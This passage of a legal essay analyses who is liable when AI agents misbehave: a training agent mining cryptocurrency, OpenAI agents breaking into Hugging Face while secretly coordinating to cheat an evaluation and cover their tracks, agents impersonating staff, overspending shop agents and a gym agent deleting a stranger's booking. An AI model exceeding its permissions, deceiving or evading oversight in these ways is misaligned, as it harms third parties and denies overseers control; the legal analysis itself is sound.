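Suppose a hotel chain runs the developer's agent on rented cloud servers to handle bookings, and the agent also mines cryptocurrency. The cloud company bills the chain for the $50,000 because the contract charges for the capacity used, whatever the reason. Trend Micro's *Cryptojacking attacks target Alibaba ECS instances* describes how customers incur such bills when criminals hijack their servers. The cloud service can add capacity automatically as demand rises, and the customer may learn of the mining only from the bill.

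The chain can try to recover the loss from the developer under their contract, but software contracts usually cap what the supplier owes. With a cap of $20,000, the chain is still $25,000 short, even counting the coins it holds. If the developer had secretly ordered its agent to mine on customers' servers, courts probably wouldn't enforce the cap, since they generally don't let a company limit liability for its own fraud. The developer would then owe $25,000 more than if the agent had started mining on its own.

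The chain has a better claim to the coins than the developer, because it put the agent to work and paid for the capacity. Many AI services' terms also give customers the rights to a model's output, though the lawyers who drafted them were probably thinking of text and code. If the chain keeps the coins without comment, the developer might argue that the chain has ratified the mining and can no longer complain about it. The chain would do better to tell the developer in writing that it is taking the coins as part payment for its loss.

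If the agent sent the coins to an address that the developer controls, the chain can rely on unjust enrichment, the branch of law that makes people give up gains they have no right to keep. The standard example is a bank customer who pays money into the wrong account. The recipient did nothing wrong but still has to repay it. English courts ask four questions:

1. Did the defendant gain something?
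2. Was it at the claimant's expense?
3. Was the gain unjust, for instance because the claimant paid by mistake?
4. Does the defendant have a defence, such as having spent the money in good faith before learning of the mistake?

The first three questions do not depend on whether the defendant was at fault, so the developer cannot answer them by saying it never ordered any mining. It holds $5,000 mined on the chain's servers without the chain's consent, and it will probably have to hand that money over.

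If the developer sent the chain a technician who mined cryptocurrency on its servers for himself, the chain could sue him for all its losses. It is less clear that the developer, as his employer, would be vicariously liable. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket Morrisons was not liable for an employee who published his colleagues' payroll data, because he was pursuing a personal grudge and not his employer's business. A technician mining for his own profit looks similar. Having a human culprit therefore would not necessarily make it easier for the chain to recover money from the developer.

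### On a stranger's machines

The law is least settled when the agent gets into the computers of someone with no connection to it, such as a university that loses $50,000 in electricity and computing time and has no contract to claim under. If the developer ordered the mining, the university has a straightforward claim for the money, and a prosecutor probably has a case.

If nobody ordered the mining, the university would probably have to prove carelessness, for example that the developer gave the agent unrestricted internet access. The closest traditional wrong, trespass to goods, requires at least a careless act in English law. Computer crimes generally require a person to have known the access was unauthorised. A careless developer may well owe the $50,000, though it would argue that some or all of it was pure economic loss.

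If the developer was careful, the university can claim only in unjust enrichment, and the dispute is over how to value the gain. The university would claim $50,000, the market price of the capacity. An American case, *Olwell v Nye & Nissen* (1946), gives it some support. An egg company in Washington state used another man's stored egg-washing machine about once a week for three years without asking. The court made the company pay for the labour it had saved, even though the owner had not been using the machine. Unlike the egg company, which wanted its eggs washed, a developer that never wanted any mining has saved nothing. English courts also let a defendant argue that a benefit it did not request was worth less to it than the market price. That argument is weak for coins the developer can sell, so the university probably recovers their value, $5,000, and bears the remaining $45,000 itself.

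The university probably can't claim the coins as its property just because its machines produced them. Someone who takes a neighbour's boat without asking and catches fish in the open sea probably owns the fish, but he owes the neighbour for using the boat. Likewise, the cryptocurrency network paid the coins to an address, and the university never owned them.

The case would be different if the Alibaba agent had taken coins that somebody already had. *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (Dent, 2026) reports that another agent did this in October 2026. The tokens came from an account the agent didn't own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*. Test tokens are play money for trying out software, so the loss was trivial. If the coins had been real, the account holder could have demanded them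 back as their owner, without having to show that anyone had been careless.

An employee who deliberately mined on the university's computers would probably have committed a crime and would owe the $50,000 personally. If he had mined for his employer's benefit, the employer would probably owe it too. The university might not have that claim against a careful developer whose agent did the same thing.

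### Why gains and losses follow different rules

The law generally leaves a loss with whoever suffers it unless there is a reason to shift it, such as a broken contract, a careless act or a rule of strict liability. The university can therefore lose $45,000 even though nobody thinks it deserved to. The coins, however, need an owner, because somebody has to have the right to spend them. Ownership rules assign them to someone, who need not have earned them. So a developer can own the coins and still owe no damages for a loss it didn't carelessly cause. The law of unjust enrichment limits this by requiring some gains to be given up without proof of fault.

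How much the university can recover can depend on whether a human ordered the mining. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* requires a conscious wrongdoer to give up its whole net profit. If the university's computing capacity was worth $5,000 and the coins $50,000, a developer that ordered the mining would lose all $50,000. An innocent developer would generally owe only the value of the capacity it used, so it would pay $5,000 and keep $45,000.

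This result is uncomfortable because it would let a developer profit from an agent that misbehaves on other people's machines, provided that nobody at the company knew. But the *Restatement* also counts someone as a conscious wrongdoer if they act despite a known risk of violating the claimant's rights. Wang's team saw the alerts recur across runs. A company that had seen this and then gave the same agent unrestricted internet access would struggle to claim innocence if the agent mined on a university's computers. The team responded by building training examples in which a task contains a hidden hazard and the agent takes a safe route. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* adds that the team tightened the model's restrictions.

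Testing an agent only just before release may miss the risk. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) measured how often versions of the open model OLMo-3 showed behaviour such as resource-seeking, deception or resistance to oversight at different points in training. The rate was 25.0% before reinforcement learning began, 46.1% around step 200 and 11.8% at the end. A developer that tested only the finished model would have seen the lowest of these rates, whereas Alibaba's firewall raised its alarms during training.

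## OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face and California's bar on blaming the AI

In July 2026, AI agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. Hugging Face is a platform on which developers share AI models, and unlike Alibaba after the mining, it had another company to blame. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI's staff ordered the test but gave no direct instruction to enter Hugging Face, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr.

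A lawsuit over the incident alleges that the agents were seeking data that would raise their test scores. If so, the break-in was self-directed but served a goal that humans had set, much as the shop agent leased servers to grow the shop.

### Who has gone after OpenAI

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim but has not sued. Tyler Whitmer, founder of the New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), told Politico that the company had indicated it would not take legal action. In an article that California Political Review republished, he also mentioned the chipmaker Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face. After those two developments, he decided it was important that somebody sue.

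A victim may have good commercial reasons to drop a claim, but Hugging Face's decision to do so leaves it bearing its own loss. It also means no court has had to decide the simplest version of the dispute, in which the damaged company seeks compensation from the developer.

LASST filed its own suit in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. CNBC reported that it appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for its rogue systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice that breaks another law or is unfair.

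LASST argues both. The other law is the state's anti-hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this, either with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". LASST blames OpenAI's decisions to disable the agents' cyber guardrails and to give them tasks they could not solve as intended. It calls the practice unfair because OpenAI makes unsafe decisions and other people bear the harm.

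Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. To its knowledge, LASST has never been the victim of an autonomous hack, so it relies on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the incident. This argument has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time countering the insurer's policy. But the court did not count time spent preparing to sue, and it required the work to have drawn resources away from something else. LASST exists to make technology safer, so OpenAI can argue that responding to a hack was part of LASST's usual work rather than a diversion from it.

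LASST does not seek damages, which are not available under the Unfair Competition Law. A private plaintiff can get a court order and the return of money the defendant took. Hugging Face would therefore receive no money even if LASST won completely.

The order LASST wants would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. If "knowingly" means that a human at OpenAI knew, the order would forbid break-ins that OpenAI directed but might not cover the kind that happened in July. OpenAI would still struggle to deny knowing what could happen if it repeated the same test after such an order.

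OpenAI calls the incident serious and the lawsuit "completely without merit". News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December 2026.

Public authorities do not need to show that they lost anything. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of that month. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he asserts that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, even during testing. A duty to *ensure* this is stricter than a duty to take reasonable care, and he does not identify the law that would impose it. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened safeguards across its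 research systems (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

If Bonta sues under the Unfair Competition Law, he can ask for up to $2,500 per violation. Cohen and colleagues report that the agents took roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. The maximum penalty would be $2,500 if the court treated the break-in as one violation, or about $42.5 million if it counted every action. The money would go to the government.

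Other authorities are at an earlier stage. Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and that attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI for information about the hack.

Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI over different conduct in June, a month before the break-in. Under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, he accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT and releasing it carelessly, and blames it for suicides and shootings. On 28 September he asked the court to stop OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

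That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI had responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that any policy should cover the whole industry. Florida's original case concerns what people at OpenAI said and released, so the state can win it without establishing what any AI agent intended.

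On 12 November, a group of non-profits including Public Citizen sued five developers to block further development of the most advanced models. They allege that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. On this theory, the lack of a human order supports the accusation, because the companies chose to run systems they knew they could not control. But a company can know that a system will sometimes misbehave without knowing which precaution it should take. LASST's complaint is easier to act on, because a developer can decide whether to leave the guardrails on.

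### Who intended the break-in?

The main American anti-hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Its best-known offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information. If an OpenAI manager had told the agents to break into Hugging Face, a prosecutor could use the manager's message to prove intent. In July the humans intended to run a test in an environment meant to keep the agents off the open internet. Someone may have been careless about the intrusion, but the offence requires intent.

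Cohen and colleagues see a way around this problem in another part of the Act, which covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. They argue that a company may be disregarding a known risk if it disables safeguards, runs a model built to exploit software and leaves the model some route to the outside.

The wording of the clause is a problem for that argument, because recklessness is enough for the damage but the access has to be intentional. A company could be extremely reckless about whether its agents would get out and still not have intended to access anyone's computer.

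Their precedents have the same weakness. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. He had not meant to do so much damage, but he had written the program to get into other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim that Porsche had damaged a car's system with a remote update. Porsche had chosen to send the update. In both cases a human wanted access and misjudged the consequences, whereas OpenAI's staff apparently did not want the access.

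The Act also lets victims sue for damages, but they must first prove a violation, which again raises the question of intent. It doesn't allow suits over negligent software design, so Hugging Face would do better to bring an ordinary negligence claim if it wanted to argue that OpenAI had built or tested its agents carelessly.

LASST alleges wilful blindness to make up for the missing knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it, which is more than recklessness. The closed test environment helps OpenAI because it suggests that the staff were trying to prevent a break-in, even if they did so badly.

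That could change because of an earlier incident that LASST's complaint also lists, an attack by OpenAI's agents in May on RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The public learned of it only after July. If people at OpenAI knew about the attack before they started the July test, LASST could argue that they expected another break-in and chose not to look. That argument is much weaker if they learned of it later. A court would want to see OpenAI's internal messages from May to July, which LASST could request if the suit reaches discovery.

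An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 tells the attorney general to prioritise enforcement of the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI" to access or damage a computer illegally. This wording fits a criminal who sends an agent to steal data better than it fits a company that was trying to measure something else when its agent stole the data.

### When the agent works for a user

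A different case concerned who accesses a website when an agent follows someone's instructions. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorise this in its store, and Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and the California statute that LASST relies on. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant away from Amazon. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that order.

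Its reasoning depended on how the product works, which Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. A user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers analyse the pictures and send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The user's own browser sends the requests to Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly.

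Amazon argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed where it went. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser feature that fills in an address. At the hearing, according to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested another analogy, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity walks in.

The court held that the shopper accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges held that this means a person, while the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and courts are supposed to prefer the narrower reading of an unclear criminal statute. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains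 that the judges treated the California claim the same way. That law is broader, but it still applies to the person who accessed the computer or caused the access.

According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the decision suggests that a developer is not automatically responsible for an agent's activity, even if it built the agent and supplies its instructions. The judges tried to limit that implication by leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, according to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. They added that Amazon can still regulate users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog that published McCarthy's article, points out that this leaves users exposed, because Amazon may pursue its own customers if Perplexity is not the one entering the site.

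On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused another request from Amazon and left its earlier ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its lawsuit. At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the judge had narrowed the amended suit but let claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). If Perplexity's servers contact Amazon directly when someone uses the assistant on a phone, the appeals court's reasoning would not protect the company there.

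OpenAI is a developer, like Perplexity, but that helps it little because its test had no outside user. OpenAI set the task and ran the agents. If an agent is a tool and its user is the one who accesses the computer, then OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, or at least caused the access. But the ruling makes another part of LASST's case harder, because LASST alleges that the *agents* acted knowingly, and it is difficult to see how a tool could know anything. A California state court does not have to follow a federal court's reading of California law, but it may well find this one persuasive. If it does, LASST would need to prove what OpenAI's people knew.

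Perplexity's users had asked for help with their shopping, so the case did not test what happens when an assistant exceeds its instructions. Suppose a woman asks for the cheapest headphones, and the assistant signs in with her housemate's saved password to use his discount. The request comes from her browser, but she did not intend to access his account. If Perplexity did not access Amazon and the assistant is not a person, nobody has intentionally accessed the account. The housemate may have another claim, but it is unclear whether anyone has broken the anti-hacking statute.

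### Inferring intent from what an agent did

At the same hearing, another panel member, Judge John Hinderaker, asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Gervais and Nay, the scholars who think lawyers exaggerate this problem, want courts to infer an AI agent's intent from its conduct, as they already do with people. Judges and juries consider, for example, whether the act served an evident purpose, whether the person kept going despite obstacles, and whether they tried to hide what they did.

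July's break-in offers plenty of evidence for such a method. LASST's complaint describes about 1,200 agents using a hidden channel to talk to each other, and about 700 of them joining the attack. According to the Politico article, an independent review found that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 secret messages about how to cheat in the evaluation and had schemed to cover their tracks. The data they were after would have helped them cheat. If human contractors had done all this, they would have little hope of persuading a jury that the break-in was an accident.

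The method is harder to apply to an incident that Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards. Several of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but some of the test environments were misconfigured and still connected. A model that has been told it has no internet access has reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. From outside, its conduct could look as purposeful and persistent as that of OpenAI's agents. To tell the two apart, a court would need to know what each system had been told and, if there was a log of its reasoning, how it had interpreted that information. Courts could still use this as evidence, but an agent's log may not accurately record why it acted.

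Even if a court decided that the agents meant to get in, it would face the harder question of whether their intent counts as that of OpenAI, the defendant. Companies can be held responsible for their employees' intent, but the law limits this. For example, a victim seeking punitive damages from a California employer for an employee's malice must show that an officer, director or managing agent authorised or approved the conduct, personally took part in it, or knowingly employed someone unfit with conscious disregard for others' safety.

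If courts applied this limit to AI agents, the victim would have to find a blameworthy human at the company, even if the agents had intended the harm. Without the limit, a company would be worse off when an agent acted maliciously than when an employee did. The company would also be liable however careful it had been, which would in effect be strict liability for something the law usually treats as a deliberate wrong. There may be good reasons to make developers pay regardless of fault, but a legislature can do that openly without treating them as having intended the harm.

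An agent's apparent intent is more useful as evidence in a negligence case. It can show that the break-in was not a random malfunction, and it may point to the missing precaution. For example, if agents broke in because they could not solve their tasks honestly, a developer can set tasks that have honest solutions, or monitor the agents more closely when a task has none.

### Section 1714.46, clause by clause

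California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants from blaming the AI as a defense, but does not address the question of intent. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, AB 316, in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and can infer from its input, for explicit or implicit goals, how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. This covers agents as well as much simpler systems, such as Matthias's learning lift. A court does not have to decide how independent a system was before applying the section.

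Under subdivision (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

In the shop example, the bar would apply to the developer, the deployer and the owner. It does not clearly apply to a company that only rented out the servers, though such a company has less need to blame the AI. The word "plaintiff" and the section's place in the Civil Code suggest that the bar covers civil lawsuits, not prosecutions. As state law, it cannot remove a defence to a federal claim under the CFAA.

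LASST cites AB 316 in its complaint, but the law's words "harm to the plaintiff" may cause it some difficulty. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems, while LASST's own harm is the time and money it spent afterwards. LASST would have to persuade the court that the AI caused that harm too.

Subdivision (c)(1) preserves every other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". The drafting is a little odd, because the plaintiff in a negligence case normally has to prove these things, and a defendant who disputes them is not raising an affirmative defence. Still, it is fairly clear that a developer can bring evidence that a human intruder did the damage, or that months of testing had given no sign of what the agent would do.

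Subdivision (c)(2) still allows evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The developer can therefore blame the user for ignoring a warning, and both can blame the victim for leaving an account unprotected. Nobody can sensibly use this clause to blame the agent, because the agent has no legal personality and subdivision (b) rules out that argument.

Courts will find it hard to enforce the distinction between (b) and (c)(1). A defendant can no longer argue that it isn't responsible because the agent decided to act, but it can still argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the agent would do. A lawyer would support either argument with the same evidence, such as a log that contains no human order. The judge will have to let jurors see the log and tell them not to conclude from it that the agent's decision relieves the defendant of responsibility.

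The section also doesn't directly address a defendant's denial that it *knew* about a break-in. OpenAI can presumably tell the court that no employee knew what the agents were doing. LASST has to prove knowledge, and OpenAI can dispute it without claiming that the agents' independence excuses the company.

The bar changes less than it may appear to. American law already treated a program as its user's instrument, so the excuse was weak even before the bar. Some bills in Congress would create a new right to sue, but AB 316 does not. A plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, so the makers of the Law Commission's thoroughly tested household robot would probably defeat a negligence claim in California as well.

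The bar does rule out one respectable argument. A defendant in a negligence case can sometimes escape liability by showing that an unforeseeable, independent act came between its carelessness and the harm. As agents get better at making plans, defence lawyers would have been tempted to describe an agent's choice as such an act. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but not that the agent's independence itself excuses them.

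The bar also stops defendants from creating a share of fault that nobody would pay. In California each careless defendant owes only its own percentage of compensation for pain and suffering. If a jury could put 40% of the fault on a delivery robot for an injury that caused $100,000 in pain and suffering, the victim would lose $40,000. Under the bar, the jury has to divide all of the fault among people and companies.

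### Dividing a $450,000 loss

Dividing fault by percentage is called comparative fault. Suppose a user runs a developer's agent, and the agent uses a stranger's servers without permission until the stranger has lost $450,000 of computing capacity. No human ordered this. Assume the stranger can sue for negligence despite the limits on recovering pure economic loss.

The jury assigns the developer 50% of the fault for releasing the agent without testing whether it stayed within its permissions, the user 30% for ignoring two warnings, and the stranger 20% for leaving an old password in place. In California, a victim's carelessness reduces the damages but does not defeat the claim, so the stranger bears $90,000 of the loss and can recover the other $360,000.

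If both defendants can pay, the developer ends up paying $225,000 and the user $135,000. If the user is insolvent, the stranger can collect the whole $360,000 from the developer. Lost computing capacity is an economic loss, and California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, which means a victim can collect everything recoverable from any one of the defendants. In 1986 the state's voters abolished this rule, but only for non-economic losses such as pain and suffering.

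| | Share of fault | Pays or bears if both defendants are solvent | Pays or bears if the user is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 50% | $225,000 | $360,000 |
| User | 30% | $135,000 | $0 |
| Stranger | 20% | $90,000 | $90,000 |

The developer then has a claim against the user for the missing $135,000, which is worth nothing while the user has no money.

If each defendant instead owed only its own share, the stranger would get $225,000 and bear the other $225,000. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, spreads an unpaid share over everyone else at fault, including the victim. The developer and the stranger would split the $135,000 shortfall 5 to 2, so the developer would pay about $321,000 in total and the stranger would bear about $129,000.

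California's rule makes a small finding of fault very expensive for a developer with money. If fault is split 5% to the developer, 75% to the user and 20% to the stranger, and the user is insolvent, the developer still pays $360,000, although its own share is only $22,500. Subdivision (c)(2) lets the developer present evidence of the user's fault, but that evidence will save it money only if it persuades the jury that the developer was not at fault at all.

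If the developer had ordered its agent to take the capacity, the developer would have harmed the stranger deliberately. California courts generally do not let a deliberate wrongdoer reduce the damages because the victim was careless, so the developer would owe the full $450,000. When the agent acts on its own and the user is insolvent, the developer owes $90,000 less.

If the *user* had ordered the agent to do it, the stranger could recover nothing, compared with $360,000 when no human had ordered it. The user would owe $450,000 but could not pay it, and the developer could escape liability by arguing that the user's deliberate crime came between the developer's carelessness and the loss. Section 1714.46 would not stop that argument, because it bars a defendant only from blaming the AI. The argument should fail if the developer ought to have foreseen that somebody would use the agent this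 way, as developers of capable hacking agents surely should.

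## Agents that overspend or break rules for the person who set the goal

OpenAI knew in July that it was testing how well its agents could hack. Most people who use an agent have more ordinary goals, such as running a snack machine at a profit or getting a place in a fitness class. They set the goal and let the agent decide how to reach it, and sometimes it uses methods they would never have approved. When an agent running a shop loses money this way, the user usually bears the first losses.

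### Project Vend and the shops that followed

In early 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let an agent nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by putting them in charge of businesses, supplied the equipment and the human labour. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the instructions but leaves the opening balance blank. Claudius had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The limit on buying was loose. The stockroom held about 30 of each product, and Claudius was not to order "excessively" more than that.

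An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others followed. Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also let customers talk it into discounts, and it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The shop lost money, and the customers who benefited were nearly all Anthropic employees.

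Nobody in charge of the shop ordered any of this, and Claudius doesn't seem to have had a plan of its own. It mostly did what customers asked. Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, *Project Vend*, suggests that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful.

In the follow-up, newer models ran the shop with better tools, and weeks at a loss became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a rule requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, which acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions, helped less. It granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The business also opened in New York and London, but humans ordered that expansion because employees outside San Francisco felt left out.

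Claudius still had no way to make payments, so a human had to check its purchases, but it made promises anyway. When an engineer asked to lock in a price for onions to be bought in January, the chief-executive agent proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, $260 in all, with the shop paying the difference if the price rose. The agent cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. Claudius also negotiated to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until a colleague told it that it had no authority to hire anyone.

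In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* let Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks. Wilkins's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* reports that Claudius started with $1,000 and at first needed human approval for its orders, but could later place orders of up to $80 on its own. The cap applied to each order, not the total, so thirteen $80 orders would have overdrawn the account.

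According to the Journal's own account, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, Claudius approved a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. A journalist persuaded it to cut every price to zero, and it fell more than $1,000 into the red. The chief-executive agent restored order for a while, until a reporter produced forged board minutes suspending the agent's powers, and everything was free again.

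A PlayStation costs several hundred dollars, far more than the $80 allowance, so unless the limit failed, a person approved or placed the order. In that case, the person's employer could hardly tell the retailer that the agent had acted alone, even though the agent chose the purchase.

The closest real parallel to the shop owner's leases comes from Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven AI-run vending machines in company offices. One agent announced a "Happy Hour" with everything priced at $1, including special orders, and customers asked for tungsten cubes and a Tesla Cybertruck. By its own estimate, the agent accepted orders that would cost about $493,345 to fill and bring in $40, when it had about $1,001 in its account. It had committed nearly five hundred times its balance, compared with sixty times the budget for the shop owner's agent. The vending agent then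 asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders, so nobody lost anything close to that sum.

None of these agents made a meaningful profit. They tried to enter new markets and win more customers, but Andon Labs saw no power-seeking beyond what growing a business requires, and no refusals to shut down. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson thought humans could not do much better at running a vending machine.

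Larger shops have proved harder. In San Francisco, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run Andon Market, a shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The lease comes to $270,000, far more than Luna's budget. Humans kept the commitments that could have ruined the business. The founders had to sign the lease themselves, and their staff still approve significant purchases, Moneywise reports. Luna chose the shop's two workers, but Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay.

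After five months Luna had a little over $60,000 left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the shop's income at about $20,000 and the bill for using Anthropic's model at about the same. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona runs an Andon Labs café using Google's Gemini model. The café spent most of its budget of just over $21,000 within weeks of opening, much of it on setup (Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026)). Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees, and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café was still unprofitable in November and that on many days the AI cost at least as much as customers spent.

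AI developers charge for the use of their models whether or not the shop earns anything. At Andon Market, the bill from Anthropic was about as large as the shop's entire income, and Andon Labs bore the losses.

Both agents also broke rules, or came close. According to etailment, Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. Mona impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department. An employer owes its workers their legal rights whoever manages them, so Andon Labs would be responsible for Luna's breaches as it would for a human manager's. If officials had granted a licence because of Mona's emails, the company could hardly keep it on the grounds that no one told the agent to write them.

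### A place in a fitness class

In the Australian case, the agent's choice left a stranger worse off. A man the press calls Andrew was using OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model carry out tasks, with one of Anthropic's Claude models. He asked the agent to book his morning gym classes, and it found a way to reserve them months further ahead than the gym allowed.

According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The booking software did not check whether users were cancelling their own places, so the agent removed the person at the top of the list and reported that Andrew was now third. He asked it to undo this, but it replied that it could not put the person back. He then had it write to the software supplier about the flaw.

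Almost everything known about the case comes from Andrew, who told his story to ABC News in August 2026. He works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers suspected him of advertising. Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class* reports that Anthropic declined to comment and the software company would not discuss security. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, issued advice in response but relied on ABC's report for its account of the case. It noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved what the agent did.

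It is less clear whether Andrew had implicitly approved it. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asks the agent to move him up the list, which is an instruction, not a question. Either way, someone fourth in a queue can become third only if a person ahead of him leaves or drops behind him. Andrew may have imagined that the agent would ask the gym politely, but he asked about something that could easily come at another member's expense, and he had given the agent the means to act on the answer.

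Criminal liability depends on this difference. The Australian offences that might apply require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, and nobody has reported any charges. If Andrew had told the agent to delete the stranger's place, he could have faced up to two years in prison, or up to ten if a court found that the deletion had impaired data. But he learned of the deletion afterwards and tried to reverse it. The early bookings are harder for him to defend, because he knew about any that he kept.

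Even if a court blamed Andrew, it would have trouble finding any damages to award the stranger, because a place on a waiting list has almost no market value. The gym could cancel the bookings or his membership. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said that any similar program could have done the same and that the latest leading models usually refuse such behaviour. But Andrew had installed the program himself, so he was both its deployer and its user, with no service provider between him and the gym.

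### When a program's deal binds its user

Andrew's agent got its results by breaking into the gym's system. When an agent signs contracts, the question is whether the person who sent it has to honour them. In the United States, that depends mostly on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Nearly every state has adopted it, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

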